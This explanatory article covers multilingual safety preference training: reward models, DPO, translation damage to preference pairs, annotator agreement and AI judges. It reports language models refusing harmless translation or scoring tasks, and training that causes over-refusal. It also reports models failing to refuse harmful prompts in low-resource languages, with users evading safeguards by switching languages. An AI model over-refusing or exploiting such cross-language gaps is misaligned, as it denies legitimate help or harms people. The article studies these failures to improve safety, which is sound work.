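# Preference-based safety training on noisy multilingual preference data

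## How preference training teaches refusal, and where language enters

Preference-based safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests using pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. The model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it its command of languages and most of its knowledge, but no consistent habit of refusing requests. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, before training it on preferences.

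Preference data are mostly English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that over 96% of the data used to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's early and much-copied example of the method, was English. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, still described preference datasets as almost entirely English. For other languages, developers rely on machine translations of English pairs, labels from another model, or a few annotators. The resulting models are often less safe in those languages. This may be because the preference data are wrong, because the model never knew the language well enough to learn from good preference data, or both.

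### One pair, from label to score

Suppose someone asks a model, in English, how to break into the house of a neighbour who is on holiday. One answer is a refusal, and another contains the start of an explanation of how to get past the lock. The prompt and the two answers become a preference pair when someone marks the refusal as better ("chosen") and the compliant answer as worse ("rejected").

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected preference labels. US-based crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more harmful one, which became the rejected answer. The researchers did not define harm and mostly let the workers rely on their own intuitions. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, had more than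 28 annotators, assisted by AI, compare answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, so clear instructions for burglary could be labeled both more helpful and more harmful than the alternative. Other researchers translate samples of this English dataset to train and test models in other languages.

Training needs numbers, and the usual way to get them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and ties the scores to the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

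P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the refusal scores 1.5 and the burglary instructions score −0.5, the reward gap (safe score minus unsafe score) is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer the refusal 88% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap. This training compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how a refusal in Swahili should score relative to a refusal in English.

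A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Developers adjust it to make this loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

For the burglary pair, the loss is about 0.13 when the gap is 2, 0.69 when the gap is zero, and 2.13 when the reward model scores the rejected response two points higher. Pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label therefore change the model most, which is a problem when the label is wrong.

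### Reinforcement learning, and DPO as the shortcut

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model in training, called the policy and written π, maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have drifted from those of the frozen copy, and the positive number β sets the price of drifting. The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Without it, the policy can wander off into odd answers that happen to score well.

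The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), which reweights the original model's probabilities by the reward. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose the model has only our two answers to choose from, refuses the burglary request 20% of the time before training, and trains with β = 0.5. The odds of refusal begin at 0.25. A reward gap of 2 multiplies them by e^4, about 55, and the refusal rate rises to 93%. If the same pair in another language has the same starting odds but a reward gap of only 0.5, the multiplier is about 2.7 and the refusal rate reaches only 40%. The reward model ranks the two answers correctly in both languages, but the smaller gap leads to fewer refusals. A different starting refusal rate would also change the outcome.

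Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same destination without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the solution above and solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Write h for the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), meaning how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. Putting the rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss then gives

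loss = −log σ(β · h_chosen − β · h_rejected)

In the toy example, raising the probability of the refusal from 20% to 93% and lowering that of the instructions from 80% to 7% gives h values of about 1.54 and −2.46. Their difference is 4, and multiplying it by β = 0.5 recovers the reward gap of 2. Each DPO update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model currently has them in the wrong order. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL penalty remains through the reference model in the formula.

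RLHF and DPO expose a model to bad text differently. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes RLHF as an online method, because the policy generates new answers during training, and standard DPO as an offline one, because it learns from a fixed collection. If the chosen answer is a clumsy machine-translated refusal, DPO trains the model to write that sentence. In RLHF, the sentence affects the policy only through the reward model's scores, which should reduce its effect on style, but a reward model that has learned to score clumsy refusals highly will still train the policy to produce them.

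### Where a second language comes in

Put the burglary pair into Swahili or Hindi and nothing in the formulas changes. Almost everything the formulas work on does.

Language first enters through the base model, which supplies π_ref. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, note that Chinese, though widely spoken, made up only 0.13% of the pretraining text of Meta's LLaMA-2. They also cite translation scores suggesting that a model can understand a language better than it writes it. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 80.1 from Hindi into English and 44.6 from English into Hindi. Scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that the model could understand a harmful request in Hindi and still struggle to write a decent refusal.

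Peppin and colleagues warn that safety prompts can lose their harmful intent or become meaningless when translated. If the burglary question is translated as a question about visiting a neighbour, the pair still has a refusal marked as the better answer, so it trains the model to refuse harmless requests.

Both answers pass through the same translator. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a training method for safety in many languages, describes translated preference data as full of unusual phrasing and inaccurate content, especially for low-resource languages. A developer can avoid the translator by having a model write the answers directly in the target language, but then depends on that model's command of the language.

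The person who set the label may not read the language. Translators of a dataset usually copy the English label, and with it the English-speaking annotators' idea of harm, which can be quite local. Bai and colleagues tried a general, international pool of crowdworkers but settled on workers in the United States after spot checks, though no systematic study, showed considerably lower quality from the international pool.

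A reward model is another source of error because its language ability comes from the language model it was initialized from. If it learned to recognize refusals from English pairs, it may give nearly the same score to a refusal in Swahili and to harmful instructions in Swahili. DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy then both generates responses and implicitly scores them, so if the policy handles Swahili poorly, both suffer.

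Finally, to evaluate the models, Wang and colleagues translated the answers back into English by machine and had an AI judge classify them, as Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) did in *The Language Barrier*. A translation error can make a sound refusal look like nonsense or hide the harm in a harmful answer.

### Measuring refusal

Researchers group languages by resource level, the amount of text available for training, which depends little on the number of speakers. Wang and colleagues chose Bengali partly because so many people speak it, but Zhao and colleagues class it as low-resource, along with Swahili. The boundaries also differ between studies. Shen and colleagues use two groups, placing Turkish in the high-resource group and Urdu in the low-resource group, while Zhao and colleagues add a medium group for Korean and Arabic. The grouping predicts safety only roughly. On the 100 translated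 prompts that Zhao and colleagues tried, both Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 were safer in medium-resource Arabic than in high-resource Chinese.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse. It is harder to measure when the model gives irrelevant replies, which happens often in languages it handles poorly. Zhao and colleagues count only a meaningful refusal as a failed attack, so an irrelevant answer counts as a successful one. Shen and colleagues instead report a harmful rate, which is the number of harmful answers divided by the total number of harmful answers and refusals. This excludes irrelevant answers. They also report a following rate, which is the share of answers that are relevant.

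The choice matters a good deal. For GPT-4 in Igbo, Shen and colleagues found a harmful rate of 38% and a following rate of 72%. Out of 100 answers, then, about 28 were irrelevant, 27 harmful and 45 refusals. Those same 100 answers give

| Way of counting | Result for GPT-4 in Igbo |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers among relevant ones (Shen and colleagues) | 38% |
| Harmful answers among all answers | 27% |
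| Everything except a meaningful refusal (Zhao and colleagues) | 55% |

All three methods give zero for French, where the harmful rate was 0% and every answer was relevant. Figures from different studies can be compared only if they use the same definitions.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness already appears in the reward model. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons, and that one trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness. Training on a mixture of both largely fixed this.

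Reward models and AI judges are measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which they rank the chosen answer above the rejected one. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on labelers whose judgements they were trained on and 69.6% on other labelers. These scores are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another. Errors in the labels also affect pairwise accuracy. A flawless judge would score 90% on data with one label in ten reversed. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the reward gap, which can matter as much as the order, as in the burglary example.

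### The first findings outside English

In 2023 and 2024, several groups gave chatbots the same harmful requests in different languages and found that the models refused far less reliably outside English. Wang and colleagues built a test of 2,800 items in each of ten languages, had professional translators proofread the machine translations, and ran four models. On average, 8.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 22.9% in the other languages, with Bengali worst at 47.0%. The gap varied widely between models. The unsafe rate rose from 10.3% in English to 18.7% in the other languages for Google's PaLM-2, and from 6.0% to 33.4% for the open model Vicuna.

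That study used ChatGPT as the judge, and human annotators who checked 1,400 of its verdicts found 88.5% of them correct. An error rate of 11.5% is not small compared with a difference of about 15 points. But judging errors alone could explain the difference only if they were mostly in one direction and mostly outside English, and such errors seem unlikely to have produced the Bengali figure.

Shen and colleagues report that 1% of GPT-4's answers were harmful in nine high-resource languages and 35% in ten low-resource ones, although the low-resource figures in their table average 30%. Nearly every answer in the high-resource languages was relevant, but in the low-resource ones the share of relevant answers ranged from 65% to 82%. Reversed safety labels would not be expected to make a model give irrelevant answers, so at least part of the failure looks like weak command of the language. Shen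 and colleagues themselves blame the scarcity of low-resource text in pretraining. Outsiders can't settle the cause for GPT-4, because nobody beyond OpenAI knows how much safety data in Igbo or Hausa, if any, went into it.

The models in these studies are long out of date, but Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) still found a gap when they reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They attributed it to a combination of causes, including limited pretraining coverage and too little preference data from native speakers.

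### Four things that go by the name of noise

Papers on this subject often call preference data "noisy" without saying what is wrong with them. The simplest fault is a reversed label. For example, an annotator might mark burglary instructions as the better answer after misreading the pair or clicking the wrong button. The noise rate counts only reversed labels, and swapping the label back repairs the pair completely.

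Swapping does not help when the label is correct but the text is damaged. A Swahili refusal that is half gibberish is still better than instructions for burglary, and a competent speaker would confirm the label. Training on this pair reinforces the right preference, but with a badly written refusal as the example. Most complaints about machine-translated data concern this kind of damage, although a badly damaged prompt can also make the label wrong.

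Annotators also apply different standards. One may treat a general remark about how locks fail as help for a burglar, while another lets it pass. Guidelines affect how often this happens. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.65% when they had to combine them into one verdict. Whole projects can differ in the same way. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that applying a stricter written policy to answers from PKU-SafeRLHF flipped labels mainly on borderline answers that gave harm-relevant facts in neutral language. It rightly calls these flips "not random noise", since each label was defensible under its own rules.

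Better guidelines will not remove real disagreement between communities. A joke mocking a monarch, for example, is ordinary satire in one country and a crime in another. Peppin and colleagues distinguish global harm, which people recognise as harmful everywhere, from local harm, which depends on a particular culture or history. They describe a dataset in eight languages for which native speakers wrote the prompts and labelled each as global or local. Taking a majority vote over annotators from several countries would make such data look cleaner but discard the judgements of smaller communities.

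Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish labeling mistakes from real differences in judgment. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons. If every disagreement came from a mistake, and both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time. If nobody made a mistake, the same 63% would mean that the researchers and the workers had different ideas of what is helpful or harmful. The two explanations call for opposite treatment of the data, and this ambiguity arose even though the text was in English and everyone could read it.

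## What translation does to a preference pair

Translation became the default way to make safety data for other languages mostly because the English sets already exist. HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons made by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and PKU-SafeRLHF are both public, and building an equivalent in another language is expensive. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) note that native speakers are costly and slow to recruit for such sensitive work, and that human red-teamers, who try to provoke models into harmful answers, rarely cover low-resource languages at scale. Zhao and colleagues instead sampled 100 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and ran them through Google Translate into six languages, which gave them 700 training pairs, counting the English originals.

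Okapi (2023) was an early large-scale attempt to build preference data through translation, covering 26 languages besides English. Its developers had ChatGPT translate 158,000 English instructions into each language. A model then answered some of the translated instructions in the target language, and ChatGPT translated the answers back into English and ranked the English versions for correctness, coherence and naturalness. Translation can turn an awkward Telugu sentence into good English, so the ranking for naturalness was partly a ranking of ChatGPT's English. Harm wasn't among the criteria, so Okapi's preference data isn't safety data. It provides 42,000 comparisons per language, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still trains on it.

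Safety researchers mostly translate the prompt and both answers from English into other languages and copy the English label. This assumes that whatever made the chosen answer better in English is still there after translation.

### One pair, broken five ways

Suppose an English set contains the question "My grandmother died in March. How do I keep her Social Security checks coming?" The chosen answer is a two-sentence refusal, which points out that collecting a dead person's benefits is fraud. The rejected answer begins "Don't tell the Social Security Administration that she has died" and goes on for another eleven sentences. (The pair is invented, but there is nothing unusual about its shape.)

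"Checks" can mean payments or inspections, and many languages have separate words for the two. If the translator picks the wrong one, the prompt becomes an odd but harmless question about how to keep some kind of safety inspection going. If the translator also carried the misreading into the rejected answer, that answer is now harmless advice about inspections. A careful speaker would prefer it to a refusal, so the copied label is wrong. If the rejected answer still describes fraud, the refusal is still better and the label is technically correct. In both cases, training on the pair teaches the model to over-refuse. Back-translation (translating the text back into English and comparing it with the original) should catch this error, because the word "inspections" would appear in the English.

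The translator may instead keep the prompt intact but drop "don't" from the rejected answer, which then opens by telling the user to inform the Social Security Administration of the death. If the rest of that answer is equally vague or harmless, both answers are safe and the label no longer reflects a difference in safety. The pair still affects training. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the reward gap wider with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the gap is zero, so it trains the reward model on whatever difference remains, in this case favouring a stock refusal over concrete advice. The push would cancel only if the two translated answers were identical. A developer could look for such pairs by translating both answers back into English and having an English-language judge compare them again. How often this happens in real data is unknown.

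Zhao and colleagues found smaller reward gaps in low-resource languages than in English, but they used pairs translated by Google Translate. Translation may have made the answers in some pairs less clearly different, which could account for part of the result. Even a model with perfect Swahili would show a small gap on those pairs. Repeating the measurement on pairs that native speakers had corrected would help separate this effect from any weakness in the model's grasp of the language.

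Translation is also more likely to introduce errors into long responses than short ones. Zhao and colleagues note that refusals tend to be concise and follow set patterns, while unsafe answers are often longer because they contain specific harmful content. If a translator gets each sentence right 95% of the time (an invented figure), a two-sentence refusal comes through intact 90% of the time and a twelve-sentence unsafe answer only 54% of the time. When the rejected answer is damaged, the label is still correct, but the model can satisfy it by favouring clean sentences over broken ones. DPO would then lower the probability of garbled advice that the model was unlikely to write anyway, and might barely change the probability of a fluent version of the same advice.

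This argument is based on the form of the loss, not on measurements. A developer could test it fairly easily by scoring the translation quality of chosen and rejected answers separately. If the chosen answers were consistently better translated, translation quality alone would predict the label.

Even a flawless translation of the pair is still about the Social Security Administration, an American agency. A Kenyan user would ask about a Kenyan pension fund, and might ask about groups or events that no English dataset mentions. The translated text and its label are correct, but the data doesn't cover these requests. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that translation usually keeps the English names, and they tested whether this matters. They replaced the phrases that made prompts harmful with either generic harmful terms or real groups, institutions and events from the target culture.

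With the rest of the wording held fixed, translated prompts and prompts with local names broke models about equally often, but often on different requests. Only 40–45% of the requests that succeeded with either kind of prompt succeeded with both, so a developer who tested only translated prompts would have missed many of the failures. Back-translation and quality scores can't detect this gap, because nothing has been mistranslated. Counting the people, places and organisations in the data by country would give a rough idea of the gap, and native speakers could say what is missing.

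Finally, the translator may refuse to translate the pair. *MultiSlav* (2025) counted empty outputs when two older language models translated Flores-101, a standard set of test sentences. GPT-3.5 returned nothing 109 times (0.55%) and PaLM-2 23 times (0.12%), always on sentences that touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. Refusals also depended on the target language, as a sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the filter for Czech. Flores-101 is mostly innocuous, so safety data would probably trigger far more refusals, and the most explicit prompts would probably be lost most often.

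A translator's refusal can be harder to find than an empty line. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual safety classifier, reports that a translator refused in Swahili and that a detector looking for English phrases let the refusal through under a harmless label. The result could be worse in a preference pair. If the chosen answer is a refusal and the translator refuses to translate the rejected one, the pair contains two refusals, and DPO lowers the probability of a good Swahili refusal. HaloGuard's developers now compare the embedding of each translation, a numerical representation of its meaning, with those of 16 stock refusals in several languages, and flag any translation with a similarity above 0.72.

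Another solution is to change the translator. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a model fine-tuned for translation refused toxic text less often than Llama 3 in every language tested. At NVIDIA, Paul, Kamath and colleagues used two translators to build Hindi training data (*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, 2025). Llama-3.1-405B translated the ordinary samples. A safety classifier picked out the unsafe ones, about 5% of the total, and sent them to Google's translation service, which typically translates such text without refusing.

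That fills the gap in coverage, but it may introduce a new cue. If Google translated nearly all the unsafe prompts into Hindi and Llama translated nearly all the safe ones, a model could learn to refuse partly based on translation style. This is conjecture, but translating a sample of the safe prompts with Google as well would be an easy precaution.

### How many translations are bad?

Published error rates are mostly for prompts rather than whole preference pairs, and are often averaged over languages. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), human annotators checked 100 prompts that Google had translated from a set of harmful technical questions, with average agreement of about 97%. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Wang et al., 2026), proofreaders went over the translations twice, and more than 99% of a random tenth of the data then passed inspection. Because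 that figure is for corrected text, it is weak evidence about the quality of raw machine translation.

A preference pair contains three texts: a prompt and two answers. If a 97% translation success rate applied to each text and errors were independent, all three would be translated successfully in about 91% of pairs, and in fewer if the longer answers fared worse than the prompts. The average could also hide poor translation in one language. For example, nine languages at 99% and one at 79% average 97%.

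Paul and colleagues applied a much stricter standard to their Hindi data. They had another model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, score every translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and formatting, and kept only those with full marks on all five. A second filter checked that the prompt and answer still fitted together. This left 100,000 of the 200,000 preference samples that Llama had translated, and 80,000 in the Google version.

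A stiff phrase or a mangled piece of code could disqualify a sample without affecting its value for safety training, so these figures aren't error rates. The judge belongs to the same Llama family as the translator that did better, which might have helped that translator. Still, half or more of the data failed a standard that a demanding developer might reasonably set, and this was in Hindi, a language with hundreds of millions of speakers.

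In lower-resource languages, checks on translation quality start to fail. Back-translation can miss overly literal translations, because a translator that renders "Social Security checks" word for word into nonsense may turn the nonsense back into perfect English. Quality-estimation models, which score a translation without a human reference, probably miss small errors that change the meaning. Dropping one "don't" from a twelve-sentence answer reverses the advice but should hardly change the overall score.

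A language model used as the quality estimator can also refuse to score a translation. In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), Llama-2-13B declined to score 4.97% of the items because the source texts contained swear words. The model is old, but refusals would presumably be more common on text chosen for being harmful.

*HaloGuard 1.0* provides the clearest case of a failed check. The project used a language model to verify that each translated prompt kept the harmful intent of the English. In a pilot on Amharic, the verifier rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that manual review and the refusal detector had confirmed as accurate. A developer who trusted the verifier would have discarded nearly all of the good data and wrongly blamed the translator. The project did find a real translation failure in Yoruba, where one provider's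 output fell into repetitive loops about 27% of the time. The refusal detector missed these loops because they weren't refusals.

Native speakers are the most trustworthy check on translated data, although translation was supposed to make them unnecessary. Neuwinger and colleagues copied each harm label from the English seed to all its descendants, then asked safety experts who spoke the languages natively or fluently to review a sample. The experts rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often rejecting a benign label because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful. The review consisted of 600 judgements in 11 languages, with one or two respondents for each language, and the prompts had been edited as well as translated. We therefore can't tell how many of the disagreements translation caused,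 but the results show that speakers of a language can reject a prompt's label even when the text sounds natural.

### Translationese and AI judges

An accurate translation often still reads like a translation, a style known as translationese. It may follow English word order too closely, for instance, or use correct but unnatural words. In a fully translated pair, both answers have this style, so it shouldn't reveal much about which one was chosen. It becomes a problem when only one answer has it, as would happen if native speakers wrote the refusals and a machine translated the unsafe answers. The model could then learn to tell the answers apart by their origin. Translationese is also a problem when an AI judge assesses a text's quality.

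*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on this directly. The researchers took human-written or high-quality translated answers and back-translated each one to produce a machine version within 5% of the original's length. In a more demanding version of the test, they also added a small factual or logical error to the machine text, so that the original was better by any standard. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the cases where it picked the same answer both times. Their bias score is the share of those cases in which it picked the machine text.

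These are some of the results for the starting Qwen3 model, before any extra training. Aya contains open-ended instructions, and Belebele contains reading-comprehension exercises.

| Language | Machine text preferred, Aya | Machine text preferred, Belebele |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Bengali | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| Hindi | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Vietnamese | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Zulu | 33.8% | 12.3% |
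| Amharic | 37.6% | 12.2% |
| Yoruba | 47.2% | not tested |

The judge in this table preferred the original more often than not, since every figure is below the 50% that random choice would score. These numbers therefore support a weaker claim than the one Zhang and colleagues make, that judges systematically favour machine-translated text. At 47.2% in Yoruba, the judge could barely tell a sound answer from a machine-translated version with a mistake, which looks more like a weak grasp of Yoruba than a preference for translated text. The difference between the two columns for Amharic and Zulu also suggests that performance depends heavily on the task, so no single number describes how well a judge handles a language.

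There is also some evidence that the judges have a real stylistic preference. They tended to choose text whose internal representation was closer to that of English, and text that was easier to predict word by word from its English translation. Both are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they are difficult to trace to particular training data. But if they hold generally, filtering translated pairs with an AI judge, as Paul and colleagues did, could favour the most literal, English-sounding sentences, leaving data that scores well but reads worse.

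Training can reduce the problem without removing it. Ordinary fine-tuning on judging examples lowered the average for the ten low-resource languages in Aya only from 27.2% to 26.6%. The researchers' own method, which trains the judge to keep signs of translation separate from the features it uses for its verdict, lowered it to 16.4%.

### Why developers translate anyway

The alternatives to translation also have problems. A model that writes directly in Yoruba may make mistakes of substance that it wouldn't make in English. This is why Okapi's developers generated their instructions and sample answers in English and used ChatGPT only to translate them. Hiring native speakers avoids this problem, but few developers can afford it for tens of thousands of pairs in dozens of languages. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues added a language by having Google translate another 100 pairs.

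Translation also keeps the content parallel. If a model refuses the grandmother question in English and answers it in Swahili, the cause must lie in the language or the translation, since the request is meant to be the same. With separately written datasets, the Swahili questions might be harder. Some training methods also need matched pairs, because they use the model's behaviour on an English pair as the target for the same pair in another language. Parallel data are easier to repair as well, because someone who finds a bad label in the English original can correct it in every language at once, although translation also copied the bad label into those languages.

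Translators have also improved, though it is hard to say how much on harmful text. Paul and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-405B because human annotators consistently rated its Hindi above that of Llama-3.3-70B and Nemotron-4-340B. They had it translate each prompt and answer whole, and told it to leave code, web addresses and formulas unchanged. Older systems tend to translate line by line and lose the connection between sentences. These improvements probably make raw translation a reasonable starting point for Hindi, provided someone checks the unsafe pairs. The Yoruba loops date from 2026, so for some languages a developer still has to check whether the translator can produce usable text.

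## Human annotators and AI judges in many languages

If a developer doesn't copy labels from English, native speakers or an AI judge must read the answers in each target language. Native speakers can also check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts. People and AI judges both mislabel pairs, but their mistakes follow different patterns.

### How native speakers built the Aya dataset

Aya Red-teaming is the dataset with global and local labels that Peppin and colleagues describe. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) describe paying native speakers to write around 900 harmful prompts per language. They also published the form that the annotators filled in.

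For each prompt, the annotator named the dialect, wrote text that fitted an assigned category of harm, and translated it into English without using Google Translate. They translated it twice, once for the message and once for the literal meaning. The annotator then ticked every category that applied and marked the prompt as harmful everywhere (global) or only in particular cultures or languages (local). The same person therefore wrote and labelled each prompt, and Aakanksha and colleagues do not describe anyone else reviewing the labels.

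The English guidelines gave three examples, two local and one global. A question about the best way to consume marijuana is local because many countries allow marijuana use. A Persian-speaking mother's question about her "little monkey" is also local, because the phrase is affectionate in some languages and very offensive in Persian. A question about building a bomb is global. "Local" therefore covered two quite different things, variation in law and variation in vocabulary.

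Annotators struggled with the distinction. The guidelines warn that many earlier submissions got this question wrong. They also tell annotators to mark culture-specific harm under Question 4, but that question is about alphabets, and the one about harm is Question 8. The instructions may therefore have caused some of the wrong labels.

| Language | Prompts | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 987 | 569 | 418 |
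| French | 813 | 450 | 363 |
| Spanish | 782 | 510 | 272 |
| Hindi | 915 | 608 | 307 |
| Arabic | 900 | 730 | 170 |
| Russian | 1,007 | 747 | 260 |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 764 | 242 |
| Filipino | 1,009 | 512 | 497 |
| All | 7,419 | 4,890 | 2,529 |

No language supplies more than 14% of the prompts, whereas InstructGPT's data was 96% English. A third of the prompts are local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The lower share in Arabic doesn't show that harm is less local in the Arabic-speaking world, because annotators chose what to write about within each category and an unknown number of the labels are wrong.

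The work was also unpleasant, because the annotators had to invent requests in categories that included suicide, rape and the sexualisation of children. A developer can rotate people off such material when there is a large pool of English speakers, but this is harder with a handful of Serbian speakers. The unpleasantness could also affect the labels, because the people whom a slur targets may be the first to quit, and their judgement matters most for local harm. This is a guess, but a developer could check it by recording who leaves.

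### Second opinions and kappa

Labelling mistakes are usually found by having a second person label the same item, but outside English there is often no second person. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint project in which AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries tested two open models in ten languages. Each institute annotated between one and three languages. Even with government backing, most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. Annotators also sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, so even a single annotator's labels aren't fully stable.

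When two people do label the same items, the share of matching labels can be misleading. Suppose two Swahili speakers each read 100 answers from a fairly safe model. Each marks 10 as harmful, but they pick the same answer only 4 times. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that both call safe, so their raw agreement is 88%. Yet anyone who marked 10 answers at random would also agree with a colleague most of the time, because nearly everything is safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

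κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark 10% of answers as harmful at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. If they actually agree 88% of the time, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha is similar but can also handle missing labels.

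*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports one of the few agreement figures for safety labels in many languages. Ten models answered prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of the answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. This averages about 250 answers and 1.5 annotators per language, though some annotators may have covered several languages. Kappa was 0.67 for the answers with more than one label. That corresponds to raw agreement of about 78% if the annotators used the four labels in about the same proportions as the AI judge did across the whole study.

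The AI judge in that study, GPT-4o, reached a kappa of 0.64 with the human labels, almost as high as the agreement between annotators. However, the annotators' guidelines mirrored the judge's prompt. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) had two native speakers label each item and also gave them the judge's policy and scoring rules. High agreement in these studies means that people and model apply the same written standard similarly. If the standard omits a kind of harm, both will miss it and kappa will stay high.

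### Mistakes and disagreements

Among the Aya examples of local harm is a question in Filipino about why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group in the Philippines whom, as Aakanksha and colleagues explain, the education system has left out. Suppose a model gives two answers. One explains politely that Badjao families move around by boat, so ordinary schooling suits them badly. The other rejects the premise and describes how schools have excluded them. Most annotators might find the first answer informative and balanced. Badjao annotators might recognise it as the usual excuse for keeping their children out, and mark it as the worse answer. (The answers and the reactions are invented.)

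Suppose one annotator in twenty is Badjao, and all the Badjao annotators hold this view while everyone else holds the opposite one. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each pair, the Badjao view wins only when at least two of the three are Badjao, which happens less than 1% of the time. A common way to clean such data is to drop annotators who often disagree with the majority, which here would remove the people who understood the question best.

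A shared standard can have the same effect without a vote. If the guidelines count only slurs and threats as harmful, the polite answer is harmless, and an annotator who marks it as harmful has made an error by definition. In *IndicSafe*, a senior reviewer decided the final labels. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but on a question like this one it replaces several people's judgement with one person's.

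Asking annotators to label an item again can help separate mistakes from differences of view, since someone who clicked the wrong button will usually correct the label, while someone with a considered view will repeat it. Vij and colleagues had annotators write down their reasons whenever they disagreed with the AI judge. They also added a "not applicable" option for edge cases, and they suggest allowing more than one label per answer. Disagreement that follows lines of region, religion or caste is more likely to be a difference of view. Detecting such a pattern requires individual labels, some information about who gave them, and more than one or two annotators per language.

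Stable, shared labels can still be wrong. If a whole group of annotators misreads the same instruction, as may have happened with the Aya question about local harm, their labels will look like a community's considered judgement. Asking annotators for their reasons would help here too.

### One set of rules, or several?

Applying the same safety rules in every language would protect people whom a local majority dislikes. One *IndicSafe* prompt asks whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, and a label that reflected the opinion of whichever caste supplied most of the annotators would be a poor guide. People who share a language can also belong to different communities. Spanish and Arabic speakers live under many legal systems, and a model often can't tell where a user is. Separate rules for each language would also let users choose the language with the most permissive rules, and Pattnayak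 and Chowdhuri warn that users can already get around safety controls by switching languages.

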